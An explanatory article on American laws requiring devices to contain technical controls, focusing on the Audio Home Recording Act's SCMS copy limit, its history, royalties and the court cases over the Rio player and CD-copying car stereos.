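# Laws that require devices to contain technical controls

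## What a technical mandate is and what it consists of

A technical mandate is a law or rule that bans making, importing or selling a class of device unless the device contains a specified function. In the main American examples, the function limits what the owner can do with the device or gives someone else information about the owner. Congress and federal agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and radio equipment, have written such requirements for audio recorders, video recorders, television receivers and drones. More recently, legislators have proposed requiring AI chips to provide evidence of their location.

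Many product laws require functions, and buyers want some of them, such as brakes on a car. A copy limit, however, serves a record company or film studio, and the person who bought the recorder has a reason to remove it. Much of the drafting in these laws deals with that incentive.

The core of a mandate can be very short. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, Congress forbade anyone to import, manufacture or distribute a digital audio recorder that does not conform to the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent system. SCMS lets a recorder copy an original but not a copy of it.

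### Circumvention bans, private licences and voluntary standards

Suppose a company sells a cheap desktop copier for sheet music. Music publishers begin to print a small green clef in the corner of pages they do not want people to copy, and Congress makes it illegal to sell a sheet-music copier unless it detects the clef and leaves the page uncopied. This law is a technical mandate because it requires the company to build a function into its copier. Other arrangements can put the same function into the copier without being mandates.

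A ban on circumvention tools would still let the company sell a copier with no detector, but it would prohibit anyone from selling a kit to disable the detector in copiers that had one. The main American ban comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and its text is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. It covers products whose primary purpose is to circumvent a control on access or copying, products with little other commercial use, and products marketed for circumvention. Congress specified that nothing in the section requires a consumer electronics, telecommunications or computing product to respond to any particular technological measure. The law professor Wendy Seltzer notes the one exception in her course materials. Analogue video recorders must respond to the Macrovision method (AGC copy control), which disrupts a recorder's automatic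 gain control so that its copy is unwatchable.

Encryption makes it harder to distinguish a technical mandate from a contract condition. A player that unscrambles a film without the copyright owner's authority can count as a circumvention tool, so a manufacturer that wants to play the film has to ask for the keys, and whoever holds them can attach conditions by contract. TV Technology's *Digital plug-and-play rules broad reach to be felt in many areas* describes one such contract, the DFAST licence, which covered patented scrambling technology on the link between a television and the cable operator's security module. The licence had rules on what a device could do with a programme and how well it had to resist tampering, much as a mandate might, but a manufacturer that didn't use the patented technology didn't need to sign. Similarly, the FCC (2003) set criteria for televisions that manufacturers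 wanted to label or market as "digital cable ready".

A voluntary standard is weaker still, since companies are free to ignore it. The broadcast flag, a marking in digital television signals, started out this way. *HDTV & Broadcast Flags* describes it as a vaguely defined field in the standard of the ATSC, the American standards body for digital television, with no guidance on what a receiver should do on finding it. Manufacturers could lawfully make televisions that ignored it. In 2003, the FCC ordered that new receivers act on the marking and prevent redistribution of the programme.

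### The parts of a mandate

For the sheet-music copier law to work, Congress would first have to define the covered devices. If the law covers any machine that can copy a page, it will include office photocopiers and every phone with a camera. If it covers only machines sold mainly for copying music at home, families can still use the office photocopier. In the 1992 Act, Congress chose a narrow definition that covers only recorders of a type that individuals commonly buy, and only if their digital recording function is designed or marketed primarily for making private copies of digital music. In the 1998 Act, it listed video recorders by tape format and added a clause to cover other analogue models.

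A marking is information that travels with a work and triggers the control in the device. Lawmakers have to decide who may add it and whether anyone must. In the United States, they have generally left that choice to the publisher or broadcaster. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 doesn't require anyone to encode a recording's copyright status, but anyone who does must do so accurately. Some mandates need no marking. For example, a device that must report its position can start doing so when the owner switches it on.

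The next part of a mandate is its compliance rules, which set out what the device must do when it detects the marking. The copier could leave the page blank, or it could print grey bars across the staves, which would ruin the copy just as well and might be cheaper to engineer. The 1998 Act gives manufacturers a similar choice of results and leaves the circuit design to them. A video recorder conforms if it detects the copy control and does not record, or if it records a picture that plays back with meaningful distortion.

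Robustness rules set how hard it must be for the owner to disable the required function, so that the copier's owner can't, for example, simply turn the detector off in the settings menu. In a news release on the broadcast flag, the FCC (2003) explained compliance as what a device can do with the content and robustness as the ability to "hack" the system. It adopted a modest test, quoted in TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation*, under which the protection had to withstand "an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". A copier with an off switch in its menu would fail this test, but one whose detector only an electronics engineer could bypass would probably pass, even if a few engineers did so. The 1992 Act contains no comparable test, and Congress relied there on a separate ban on circumvention devices and services.

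A strict copier law would also hurt people it was not meant to stop. An orchestra's librarian copies parts all day with the publisher's permission, so the law exempts professional copiers. It also exempts second-hand machines and gives manufacturers time to redesign. The recorder statutes likewise exempt professional equipment, and the 1998 Act allows people to resell recorders that were lawful when new. But if a "professional" copier costs the same as a home one, households will buy the professional one to avoid the controls. Congress tried to prevent this by defining professional recorders by their design, marketing and intended users.

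The duties described so far all fall on the manufacturer, so publishers could still abuse the system, for example by printing the green clef on hymns that went out of copyright a century ago. Encoding rules limit when a publisher or broadcaster may switch the restriction on. The 1998 Act has quite strong ones. Film companies may use the Macrovision method on prerecorded tapes, but nobody may use it to stop a household from taping an ordinary free broadcast. By contrast, the FCC declined to bar the use of the broadcast flag even on news and public affairs programmes. Encoding rules make a large difference to what device owners lose, arguably as large as compliance rules do.

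Finally, a mandate sets penalties for breaking it. Under the 1992 Act, a court can award up to $2,500 for each non-compliant device. If the copier law used the same figure, a company that sold 10,000 copiers without detectors could owe $25 million. The 1998 Act sets a range of $200 to $2,500 per device. A person who breaks that law wilfully and for profit also risks a fine of up to $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence. Both statutes also penalise misuse of the marking. Under the 1992 Act, a company that encodes false copyright information on digital music owes up to $25 per recording.

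### Why copyright owners wanted mandates

Film studios first tried to get a technical control on video recorders through the courts. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They sought damages from Sony but nothing from the viewers who had taped their programmes. They also asked for an order that would either end sales of the machine or require Sony to make it incapable of recording copyrighted programmes off the air. That requirement would in effect have been a technical mandate imposed by a judge.

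The trial court ruled for Sony, but an appeals court found it liable. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). The case concerned contributory infringement, which makes one person liable for another's breach of copyright. Borrowing a rule from patent law, the majority held that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

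The Betamax met that test because people mostly used it for time-shifting (recording a programme to watch once later). Officials from professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to people time-shifting their broadcasts, and so did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. The two studios owned well under 10% of what was on television, and an order in their favour would have affected everyone else's programmes too. Even where the owner had not agreed to time-shifting, the majority found it to be fair use, which needs no permission, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

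A marking system partly addresses the point about other people's programmes. The Betamax could not distinguish Rogers's work from Universal's, but with markings, only the owners who object to copying need to mark their programmes. Marking does not address the fair use point, because a machine that detects a marking cannot determine whether a particular copy would be lawful.

*Sony* left manufacturers with no duty to add copy controls, and the law has since moved further in their favour. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable because they had promoted their software for infringement, but added that failing to take steps against infringement would not be enough on its own. The Court repeated that point in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), where a jury had returned a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider.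 The majority found the provider not liable and limited contributory infringement to companies that induce infringement or sell a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but objected that the earlier cases had left room for other grounds for liability.

A copyright owner who wants a copy limit in every recorder therefore cannot get one by suing over its absence. Persuading manufacturers is also hard, because the first company to add the limit sells a worse recorder than its competitors, whereas a statute binds all of them at once. The 1984 majority referred the studios to Congress, which it said might well "take a fresh look at this new technology". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress can still legislate after *Cox*, since copyright liability rests on a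 statute it can amend.

### Statutes, agency rules and enforcement

Congress can create a mandate by passing a statute, as it did with the two recorder laws. An agency can create one by writing a rule, which also has the force of law, but only under powers that a statute gives it. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then adopts a final version. Final rules go into the Code of Federal Regulations, where the agency lists the statutes it relies on. For example, the eCFR's *Radio Frequency Devices*, which contains the FCC's rules for unlicensed radio equipment, opens with a list of eight sections of federal law.

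That list matters because an agency can overstep its powers. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) explains that section 302 of the Communications Act lets the agency make reasonable rules on the interference that radio-emitting devices might cause. That wording easily covers a limit on stray emissions, but not a rule about what a television does with a programme after receiving it. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), which set out the broadcast flag rules, cited thirteen sections of the Communications Act and the agency's "ancillary authority", a power to regulate matters not expressly assigned to it when this serves duties that are. A federal court struck the rules down in 2005. If Congress had enacted the same requirements itself, opponents would have had to show that they were unconstitutional.

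Enforcement also differs. The recorder statutes rely heavily on private lawsuits. A record company or studio injured by a breach can sue the manufacturer, and the court can order the manufacturer to stop selling the devices. Under the 1998 Act, the court can also order the devices destroyed. Private lawsuits work when the injured party is rich and motivated, but they would work less well for a function that protects the public at large, because each person may suffer too little to sue. Both statutes also cover importers, so a plaintiff who cannot easily reach a foreign factory can sue the company that imports its products.

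The FCC requires manufacturers to show that radio equipment complies before anyone imports or markets it. Devices with the greatest potential to cause interference need certification, which the FCC says requires testing by an accredited laboratory that it recognises. The agency can also use the authorisation process to check that a device contains a required function, as it now does for white-space devices, which are unlicensed transmitters that use vacant television channels. It verifies that these devices recheck a database of the channels open to them.

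## The copy limit in digital audio recorders

Congress took more than five years to pass the first of the two recorder mandates. The first bills appeared in early 1987, as digital audio tape (DAT) was coming onto the market, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Audio Home Recording Act in October 1992. The early bills would have stopped people from making any digital tape of a marked recording. The Act instead limits copies of copies. It also imposes a royalty on recorders and blank media and bars copyright suits against people who tape music at home.

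### Digital tape and home copying

Sony showed a prototype of DAT in 1983, as Mellor (1990) recounts in *From Studio To Street*, and launched the format in 1987. The cassette was smaller than an ordinary one and stored sound as numbers, as a compact disc does. Analogue tape picks up noise each time someone copies it, so the sound gets worse with each generation of copies. When Representative Henry Waxman introduced the *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* in the House, he pointed out that even the thousandth generation of DAT copies would match the original's quality. Record companies could no longer expect poor sound to end a chain of copies, because one disc could supply a whole school, with each pupil copying from the last.

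Home taping was already widespread. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, commissioned a survey of 1,500 people in the autumn of 1988. Its report *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989) found that four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped recorded music in the past year. Much of this taping was of records and compact discs, for use in the car or a portable player. Most people thought it acceptable to copy music for themselves or a friend, as long as nobody sold the copies.

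The music industry's losses from home taping were disputed. The Senate Judiciary Committee collected the competing figures in its report *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). Record companies put their losses at nearly $1 billion a year. A telephone survey commissioned by music publishers and songwriters estimated about 322 million lost sales, but it relied on people's guesses about what they would have bought if they had been unable to tape. The Office of Technology Assessment found that tapers bought more recordings than other people. Keen listeners probably do more of both, so this doesn't show that taping helped sales, and the agency could not determine the overall effect.

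The law was unclear too. In *Sony*, the Supreme Court had approved of taping television programmes to watch later. Electronics companies thought the decision covered nearly all home taping, while the music industry thought it applied only to video. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the record companies' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), had threatened to sue companies that sold DAT recorders in the United States.

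### Copycode

The record companies also wanted a technical control, and CBS Records had developed one called Copycode. In February and March 1987, Senator Al Gore and Representative Waxman introduced bills to require a copy-prevention circuit in digital audio recorders.

Copycode put its marking in the music itself. Before releasing an album, a record company would run it through an encoder that cut out a narrow band of frequencies around 3,840 Hz, near the top of a piano's range. A circuit in the recorder compared the sound in that band with the sound just above and below it. If the band was much quieter, the circuit treated the gap as a marking and stopped the recording.

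Opponents said that the gap would spoil the sound and that the detector would block unmarked music. Congressional committees asked the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, to find out whether Copycode worked, whether it harmed the sound and how easily people could bypass it. The RIAA and its opponents in the Home Recording Rights Coalition agreed to pay for the study. The bureau's engineers reported in *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* (Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues, 1988) that Copycode did not work as intended, harmed the sound and was easy to bypass.

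The detector missed the marking on about half of the tracks tested for this fault, so the recorder copied music it should have blocked. It also blocked some music that had no marking, because some music has a natural gap near 3,840 Hz. This happened on 16 of 502 tracks, or about 3%, and those tracks came from 10 of the 54 discs in the sample. A buyer with a few dozen discs would soon have run into this error.

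In the first sound quality test, 87 people listened to short selections from 24 sources without knowing which versions had the gap. The effect was fairly subtle, but listeners could detect it in some selections. In a second test, 15 experienced listeners switched between the two versions of each of ten selections. For two of the ten, 12 of the 15 listeners correctly identified the altered version. If everyone had been guessing, 12 or more would have been right less than 2% of the time for any one selection.

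The engineers also built simple circuits, costing around $100, to defeat Copycode in five ways, and all five worked. One added a little filtered noise to fill the gap. Bell and colleagues had tested only the equipment that CBS supplied, and CBS might have been able to improve the detector's accuracy. Bypassing looks harder to prevent, because the detector relied on a gap at a known frequency and anyone could fill it.

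Copycode failed the tests. The RIAA's president, Jason Berman, vowed that March to sue any manufacturer that marketed a consumer DAT recorder, according to an interview in Stereophile's *DAT*. But Sony, which made DAT recorders, had bought CBS Records in January 1988, and *Digital Audio Tape*, a short history of the format, dates the softening of CBS's opposition to that purchase.

### The Athens agreement and *Cahn v. Sony*

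Record companies and manufacturers met in Athens in June 1989 and signed a memorandum, which they announced on 28 July. The parties included the RIAA, its international counterpart, and 15 Japanese and European companies, among them Sony, Philips and Matsushita. They agreed on the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), which developed from a Philips proposal called Solo-Copy. SCMS stores its markings as data next to the music, so it doesn't affect the sound.

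The record companies accepted direct digital copying from compact discs, which earlier consumer DAT recorders could not do because they recorded at a different sampling rate. In return, the manufacturers agreed to limit what owners could do with the resulting tapes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the memorandum obliged the parties only to recommend SCMS to governments. A company that signed it could still sell recorders without SCMS until a law required it.

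The memorandum did not settle the question of royalties, and the deal nearly failed as a result. Songwriters and music publishers earn a payment on each recording sold, but SCMS would let a household make any number of tapes from one disc without paying them. They opposed the bills that Waxman and Senator Dennis DeConcini introduced in 1990 to require SCMS in DAT recorders, and the bills failed.

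Sony began selling recorders with SCMS in the United States anyway, in June 1990. On 9 July the lyricist Sammy Cahn and other songwriters and publishers sued it in New York on behalf of a class of 40,000 copyright owners (Kraut, 1992, *The Audio Home Recording Act*). In *Cahn v. Sony*, they argued that Sony was liable for contributory infringement and asked the court to ban imports of its DAT recorders and blank tapes. Film studios had made a similar argument about Sony's Betamax video recorder and lost, but no court had decided whether the reasoning in the *Betamax* ruling also protected a machine for copying albums sold in shops.

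No court decided the question in *Cahn* either. In June 1991 all sides agreed to support a bill that combined SCMS with royalties, and the songwriters' suit ended in July without prejudice, which left them free to sue again if the deal collapsed. DeConcini introduced the bill on 1 August. Other countries' royalties were another reason for including one in the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, seventeen countries already had home-taping royalties, and some of them paid American musicians nothing because the United States paid no such royalty to their musicians.

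### How SCMS decides what to record

When a CD player sends music to a recorder over a digital cable, it also sends inaudible data in blocks of 192 bits. SCMS uses some of the first 16 bits in each block, numbered 0 to 15. The Senate Judiciary Committee's version of the bill includes a technical document with the full rules.

Bit 2, the copyright bit, is 0 if the copyright owner asserts protection and 1 if not. Bits 8 to 14 form a category code, which identifies the type of machine sending the music, such as a CD player, a tape deck or a broadcast receiver. Bit 15, the generation bit, distinguishes an original, such as a disc from a shop, from a copy.

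The recorder needs the category code to interpret the generation bit. When the signal comes from a tape deck, a generation bit of 1 means an original and 0 means a copy, but most optical disc players use the opposite values. Ordinary CD players cannot control the generation bit. When one of them plays a copied disc, it switches the copyright bit between 0 and 1 several times a second, which the recorder recognises as the sign of a copy.

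If the recorder makes the recording, it writes a two-bit code on the new tape. The code 00 permits unlimited copying, 10 permits no further digital copies, and 11 permits one more generation of copies. The table lists the main outcomes for a consumer DAT recorder.

| What the recorder receives | Copyright bit | Result | Code on new tape | Digital copies of the new tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CD or tape, copyright asserted | 0 | Records | 10 | None |
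| Original or copy, no copyright asserted | 1 | Records | 00 | Unlimited |
| Tape copy of a protected recording | 0 | Does not record | No tape | No tape |
| Disc copy of a protected recording, from an ordinary CD player | Switches between 0 and 1 | Does not record | No tape | No tape |
| Digital broadcast sent with no copyright information | 0, set by the receiver | Records | 10 | None |
| Analogue sound, through a converter that carries no copyright information | Ignored | Records | 11 | One generation |
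| Machine with an unrecognised category code | Ignored | Records | 10 | None |
| Signal in the professional format | Not used | Does not record | No tape | No tape |

Suppose Maya buys a CD and copies it to a tape. Her CD player sends a copyright bit of 0, a generation bit of 0 and the code for a CD player. Her recorder identifies a protected original, makes the copy and writes 10 on the tape. She lends the tape to Tom, who connects a tape deck to his own recorder and tries to copy it. The deck reads the 10 and sends the same two bits as Maya's CD player, but with the code for a tape deck. With that code, the bits mean a protected copy, so Tom's recorder does not record.

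Maya can still make as many tapes as she likes from the CD. The markings record how far a tape is from the original, and neither the disc nor the recorder counts copies. If she wants 200 tapes for her school, she can play the disc 200 times. Tom can also borrow the CD and make his own tape.

This still greatly slows the spread of copies. Suppose everyone who has the album makes one copy a week for a friend. Without SCMS, the number of copies doubles every week, and after ten weeks there are 1,023 tapes. With SCMS, only Maya can make copies, so there are ten. The limit does little to stop someone who is willing to make tapes all day, as a commercial pirate might well be.

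Tom can also make tape B by playing Maya's tape into his recorder's analogue input. Analogue sound carried no copyright markings that recorders of the time could read, so his recorder treats the music as a new original and writes 11. He can then make digital copies of tape B for his friends, but they cannot make digital copies of those copies. The analogue step slightly reduces the sound quality, but only once, because every later copy is digital. SCMS did not apply to ordinary analogue cassette recorders.

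The analogue rule could also hinder people who were not copying anyone else's music. If a band records its own song through the analogue input, the tape gets the code 11. The guitarist can make a digital copy for the drummer, but the drummer cannot make one for the singer, even though the band owns the song. Holt complained in *SCMS Scams* about this effect on uncopyrighted recordings, and suggested that recorders should restrict further copying only when they detect the anti-copy marking on a commercial disc. That would have helped the band, but it would also have let Tom make unlimited digital copies of tape B.

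### Section 1002 and its penalties

In the final *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, Congress left out the technical document. The statute names SCMS but does not define it, so an engineer has to look elsewhere for the bits. Section 1002 of title 17, the copyright title of the U.S. Code, gives manufacturers three ways to comply:

- They can use SCMS itself.
- They can use a different system with the same functional characteristics, provided that it exchanges copyright and generation information accurately with SCMS devices.
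- They can use any other system that the Secretary of Commerce has certified as prohibiting unauthorised serial copying.

The alternatives gave companies some room to develop new formats. A company could arrange the bits differently on its own discs, for example, as long as an SCMS recorder could act on the player's output. Any interested party could ask the Secretary to verify that such a system was equivalent. The third option had no explicit compatibility condition, but the company needed approval first.

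The mandate also applies to digital audio interface devices, machines designed specifically to send digital audio to a consumer recorder. Without this rule, a company could have sold a device that passed on the music without the markings.

Section 1002 separately bans making, importing or distributing any device, or offering or performing any service, whose "primary purpose or effect" is to bypass or deactivate the copy control. Because effect is enough, a seller cannot avoid the ban by claiming that the product was meant for something else. The ban does not cover a household that only uses such a device.

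The rule against false markings protects both copyright owners and people who make copies. It covers a recording's category code, copyright status and generation. A pirate breaks the law by marking a copy as an original, and so does a publisher that marks an uncopyrighted recording as copyrighted. Broadcasters that choose to send copyright information must also send it accurately.

Section 1009 caps statutory damages at $2,500 per device, $25 per recording, and $10,000 for a false marking in a transmission. The injured copyright owner can choose actual damages instead. A court may double the award against a company that commits another violation within three years of losing a case. If a company had no reason to know that it was breaking section 1002, the court may reduce the total to as little as $250. The court can also order a company to modify or destroy devices that do not comply.

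The Senate Judiciary Committee had proposed a harsher minimum of $1,000 per device, but with a general cap of $1 million on a judgment. Congress dropped both, which left judges wide discretion. The damages go into the royalty pool, which the plaintiff shares with everyone else entitled to royalties. This weakens the incentive to sue, although the court can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

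### Royalties and protection from lawsuits

Under section 1004, the first company to make or import a digital audio recorder and distribute it in the United States pays a royalty of 2% of the transfer price, which is roughly the wholesale or customs value. The royalty is at least $1 and at most $8 per device, or at most $12 if the device contains more than one recorder. For blank digital media, the rate is 3% of the transfer price, with no minimum or maximum.

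The royalty on a recorder with a transfer price of $300 is 2%, or $6. On one priced at $600, 2% would be $12, but the cap reduces it to $8. The royalty on a blank tape priced at $5 is 15 cents, so the buyer of the $600 recorder would need to buy 54 tapes for their royalties to exceed the recorder's. Congress allowed copyright owners to ask for higher caps from the sixth year if more than a fifth of payments were at the maximum, but increases could not exceed the rate of inflation.

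The Copyright Office collects the royalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee calculated that record companies receive about 38% and featured artists about 26%. Songwriters and music publishers, who had blocked the 1990 bill, get just under 17% each, or a third of the total between them. The remaining 3% or so goes to session musicians and backing singers.

Critics objected that the royalty charged people whether or not they copied anyone's music. The Congressional Research Service (1992) noted that some buyers would never use their blank tapes for home taping. The band recording its own songs pays the same 3% as Maya does. A royalty on blank media rises with how much people record, whereas one on recorders charges an occasional user as much as someone who tapes every day. Congress used both and kept the rates low, which limits both the unfairness and the compensation.

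In return, section 1008 bars copyright suits over the manufacture, import or sale of digital and analogue audio recorders and blank media. It also bars suits against consumers for using them noncommercially to record music. Companies that had delayed selling digital recorders for fear of a lawsuit could now sell them. The chairman of Tandy, a large American electronics company, told senators that the bill would let his firm focus "more on marketing strategies and less on litigation strategies".

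The protection from lawsuits is much broader than the mandate. Analogue cassette recorders have no copy limit and pay no royalty, but Congress protected their makers and users as well. Consumers also keep their protection when a manufacturer breaks the rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought it unfair to expose them to a lawsuit because a company further up the supply chain had left out SCMS or failed to pay the royalty.

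The section bars the lawsuits but does not declare home taping lawful. The committee left that question open so that nobody could use the answer in disputes over video or software. This makes no practical difference to Maya while she tapes music for herself and her friends. If she starts selling tapes, a record company can sue her as before.

### The professional exemption

A studio engineer may need to copy a master tape, edit the copy and then copy the result, which SCMS prevents. The Act therefore exempts professional recorders from both the copy control and the royalty. The exemption is difficult to apply because the sound on a professional tape is no different from that on a home tape, and a recorder cannot detect who bought it.

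The Senate Judiciary Committee had proposed an elaborate test for whether a recorder was professional. Packaging and advertising would have to bear the word "professional" or the letter P. Courts would also consider eight factors, including the machine's price, where it was sold and what its buyers did for a living. If a company sold far more "professional" recorders than there were studios to use them, that would count against it. In the final Act, Congress kept only the general test of professional design, marketing and intended use, and left the detailed requirements to the Secretary of Commerce.

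Even a legitimate exemption for professionals weakened the control. The committee's technical rules let them set the SCMS markings to suit their work. A tape marked for free copying could then be copied from one consumer recorder to the next without limit, because the recorders follow the marking and cannot check whether it is accurate. The ban on false markings made it illegal to misuse the exemption on copyrighted music, but not technically difficult.

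The exemption also mattered because professionals were DAT's best customers. They valued its reliability and ease of editing, according to Stereophile's *Sony DTC-2000ES DAT recorder*. *Behind The Scenes* (1990), a column in *Audio* magazine, describes how small studios in basements and garages adopted DAT because it was much cheaper than other digital equipment. A definition based on the machine's intended users handles such people badly, because a musician with a garage studio is a professional on some days and a home taper on others.

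### What happened to the recorders

DAT never replaced the analogue cassette in ordinary homes. Two other digital formats arrived in 1992, the year of the Act, when Philips and Matsushita introduced the Digital Compact Cassette and Sony introduced the MiniDisc. All three fell far short of the success of the cassette and the CD, according to *Digital audio on tape*, an enthusiast's history.

SCMS allowed perfect digital copies of CDs. Museum of the Fallen, a website about discontinued products, attributes much of DAT's failure with consumers to a chip that blocked such copies, a description that fits the earlier consumer machines better than SCMS. *Peter W. Mitchell Asks* reported that Japanese buyers regarded those earlier machines as crippled because they could not copy a CD digitally. In this respect the Athens agreement made DAT more useful to consumers.

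The copy limit probably put off fewer people than is often supposed. People in the 1988 survey mostly taped albums to play in the car or on a portable player, which requires one copy of an original, and SCMS always allowed that. Amateur musicians and tape traders had the most reason to mind. They were keen customers but a small part of the market Sony had hoped for.

Price is a stronger explanation. Mitchell put a DAT recorder at about $2,000. GadgetGuy's *Time warp* puts the mainstream models at around $2,500 and a blank tape at $15, when an ordinary cassette cost $3. A family that wanted to play an album in the car could buy many cassettes for the price of a recorder, and engine noise would mask most of the difference in sound.

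The legal dispute kept DAT off the American market for about three years (four, according to Stereophile), from its launch in 1987 until Sony's first sales there in June 1990. The delay also affected the price, since manufacturers had expected large American sales to bring it down. In early 1989 they were still waiting, according to another *Audio* article, *DATs THE WAY IT IS* (1989). It is therefore hard to say how much damage the delay did on its own. But the threat of lawsuits that caused the delay began before anyone had proposed SCMS, and the agreement on SCMS helped to end the delay.

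DAT was on sale in Japan without SCMS and without the American dispute, but the market there was still "real soft" at the start of 1989. Shops were discounting Sony's second-generation home recorder, which had an official price of 160,000 yen, or about $1,230. This suggests that DAT would have struggled even without a mandate, though the comparison is imperfect because the Japanese machines couldn't copy CDs directly and their makers had no American sales to help them cut costs.

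The later formats, Digital Compact Cassette and MiniDisc, reached American shops when the legal dispute was nearly over, so a long delay cannot explain why they did poorly there. They had to comply with the copy limit, but they also had to compete with cassettes that people already owned and, before long, with recordable CDs. On balance, the evidence suggests that price and competition were the main causes, that the delay made the price problem worse, and that SCMS played a smaller part. This evidence is of little use for judging how well SCMS protected music, because so few households ever owned a machine that contained it.

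Sony stopped making DAT recorders in 2005 and blank tapes in 2015, according to Museum of the Fallen. Section 1002, *Incorporation of copying controls*, was still in the U.S. Code in 2026. It applies to anyone who sells a recorder that meets the Act's definition, but most devices that people now use to copy music do not meet it.

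## Why computers and music players fell outside the audio law

The Audio Home Recording Act covers only devices that meet three linked definitions. Computers do not meet them, and appeals courts have held that a portable music player and several car stereos do not either.

### The three definitions

Section 1001, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 101*, defines a "digital audio recording device" as a machine of a type that individuals commonly buy, with a digital recording function designed or marketed mainly for making a "digital audio copied recording" for private use. The machine must also be able to make such a recording. A recorder built into a larger machine, such as a hi-fi, still counts. Dictation machines, answering machines and professional models are exempt.

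A "digital audio copied recording" is a digital copy of a "digital musical recording". The copy can come directly from another digital musical recording or indirectly from a transmission, such as a radio broadcast.

A digital musical recording is a physical object, such as a CD or a tape. It may contain only sounds and material incidental to them, and Congress defined "incidental" as related and relatively minor. An object does not count if its sounds are all speech, or if it contains any computer program other than one that helps to play the sounds.

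Suppose Maya copies a CD to a digital tape. The disc and the tape contain only music, so both are digital musical recordings, and the Act covers her tape recorder. She then copies the CD to her computer's hard drive, which also contains a word processor. Because of that program, the drive is not a digital musical recording, even though it holds the same music. If she later copies a song from the drive to another machine, that machine is not copying from a digital musical recording. The computer also does not meet the first definition, because the main purpose of its recording function is not to copy music.

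The same chain of definitions limits the royalty on blank media to media that companies mainly market, or consumers most commonly use, for copying music on a covered recorder. If consumers mostly use computers to record on a type of blank disc, their use does not bring that disc within the Act, however much music they copy onto it.

### The Rio

The record companies tested these definitions in court against the Rio, a portable player that Diamond Multimedia launched in 1998. It held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which take up about a twelfth of the space of the original recording. Owners loaded songs from a personal computer through a cable and listened through headphones. The Rio could not send songs to another device, but owners could move a memory card from one Rio to another.

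The RIAA and the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which pursues royalties for performers and record companies, asked a court to stop sales of the Rio because it did not contain SCMS. They also sought royalties. According to Internet Library, the trial judge decided that the Act covered the Rio but refused to stop sales because royalties could make up for any harm. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also refused, but because it found that the Act did not cover the Rio (*Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain, 1999).

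The Rio copied from hard drives, and hard drives contain programs. The record companies argued that Congress had meant to exempt only the copying of programs, and they cited a House report that described the exclusion that way. Judge O'Scannlain answered that Congress had excluded objects that contain programs, so the exclusion applied to anything copied from such an object, including songs.

The record companies also argued that the Rio would copy "indirectly from a transmission" if someone taped a song from the radio, loaded it onto a computer and then copied it to the Rio. The court thought "indirectly" described the taping itself, because a listener who tapes a song from the radio copies the station's CD by way of the broadcast. On the record companies' reading, the Act would have restricted copies made from a recording of a broadcast while leaving people free to record straight from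 the radio.

The trial judge had warned that exempting hard drives would make the Act ineffective, because any recorder that took its music from a computer would be exempt. Judge O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

He also thought that SCMS would achieve nothing in a Rio. MP3 files generally carried no copyright markings, so a Rio with SCMS could have recorded them anyway and labelled them as originals, which other recorders could then copy. The Rio as sold allowed less copying, because it could not transfer songs to other devices.

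### Car stereos that copied CDs

In 2014 the Alliance sued General Motors, Ford and FCA, the maker of Chrysler cars, over vehicles that could copy the driver's CDs onto a built-in hard drive and play the music later without the disc. Unlike the Rio, which copied music from a hard drive, these cars copied music onto one. The Alliance wanted the carmakers and their suppliers, DENSO, Clarion and Mitsubishi Electric, to pay royalties and install copy limits.

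The source this time was a CD, which is plainly a digital musical recording. The Alliance argued that this was enough, and that the copy could be on any kind of object. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, largely because the Act describes a copy made directly from "another" digital musical recording. Judge Edwards (2020), in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc*, pointed out that wording. It …means the copy must also be a digital musical recording, just as a key cut from "another brass key" must also be brass, so a drive full of software did not qualify.

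The Alliance had a reasonable explanation for the word "another". An earlier draft of the bill had used "phonorecord", a broad copyright term for an object that contains recorded sound. A copy of a phonorecord is normally a phonorecord too, so "another" had no practical effect in that draft. Congress later substituted the narrower term "digital musical recording" and, according to the Alliance, failed to notice that "another" now restricted the copies too. The definition also required the copy to be in a digital format, which is redundant if every copy must be a digital musical recording. Edwards acknowledged this redundancy but preferred it to a reading that ignored "another" completely.

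He also found support in Section 1008 of the Act, which protects home copying from lawsuits. The only digital copies it mentions are digital musical recordings made by consumers. If the Alliance had been right, some people could have bought a recorder on which the royalty had been paid and still lacked protection when they used it.

As a fallback, the Alliance argued that the partition where the systems stored music, a section of the drive that software treats as a separate drive, was a physical object in its own right because someone could trace its edges on the disk. The drives also held maps, satellite radio software and, in some Ford systems, the program that displayed the picture from the rear camera. Edwards assumed that the partitions contained only music, but held that the object to examine was the whole disk. Otherwise, a lawyer could always single out the part of a disk that held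 the songs, and the exclusion for objects with programs would mean very little.

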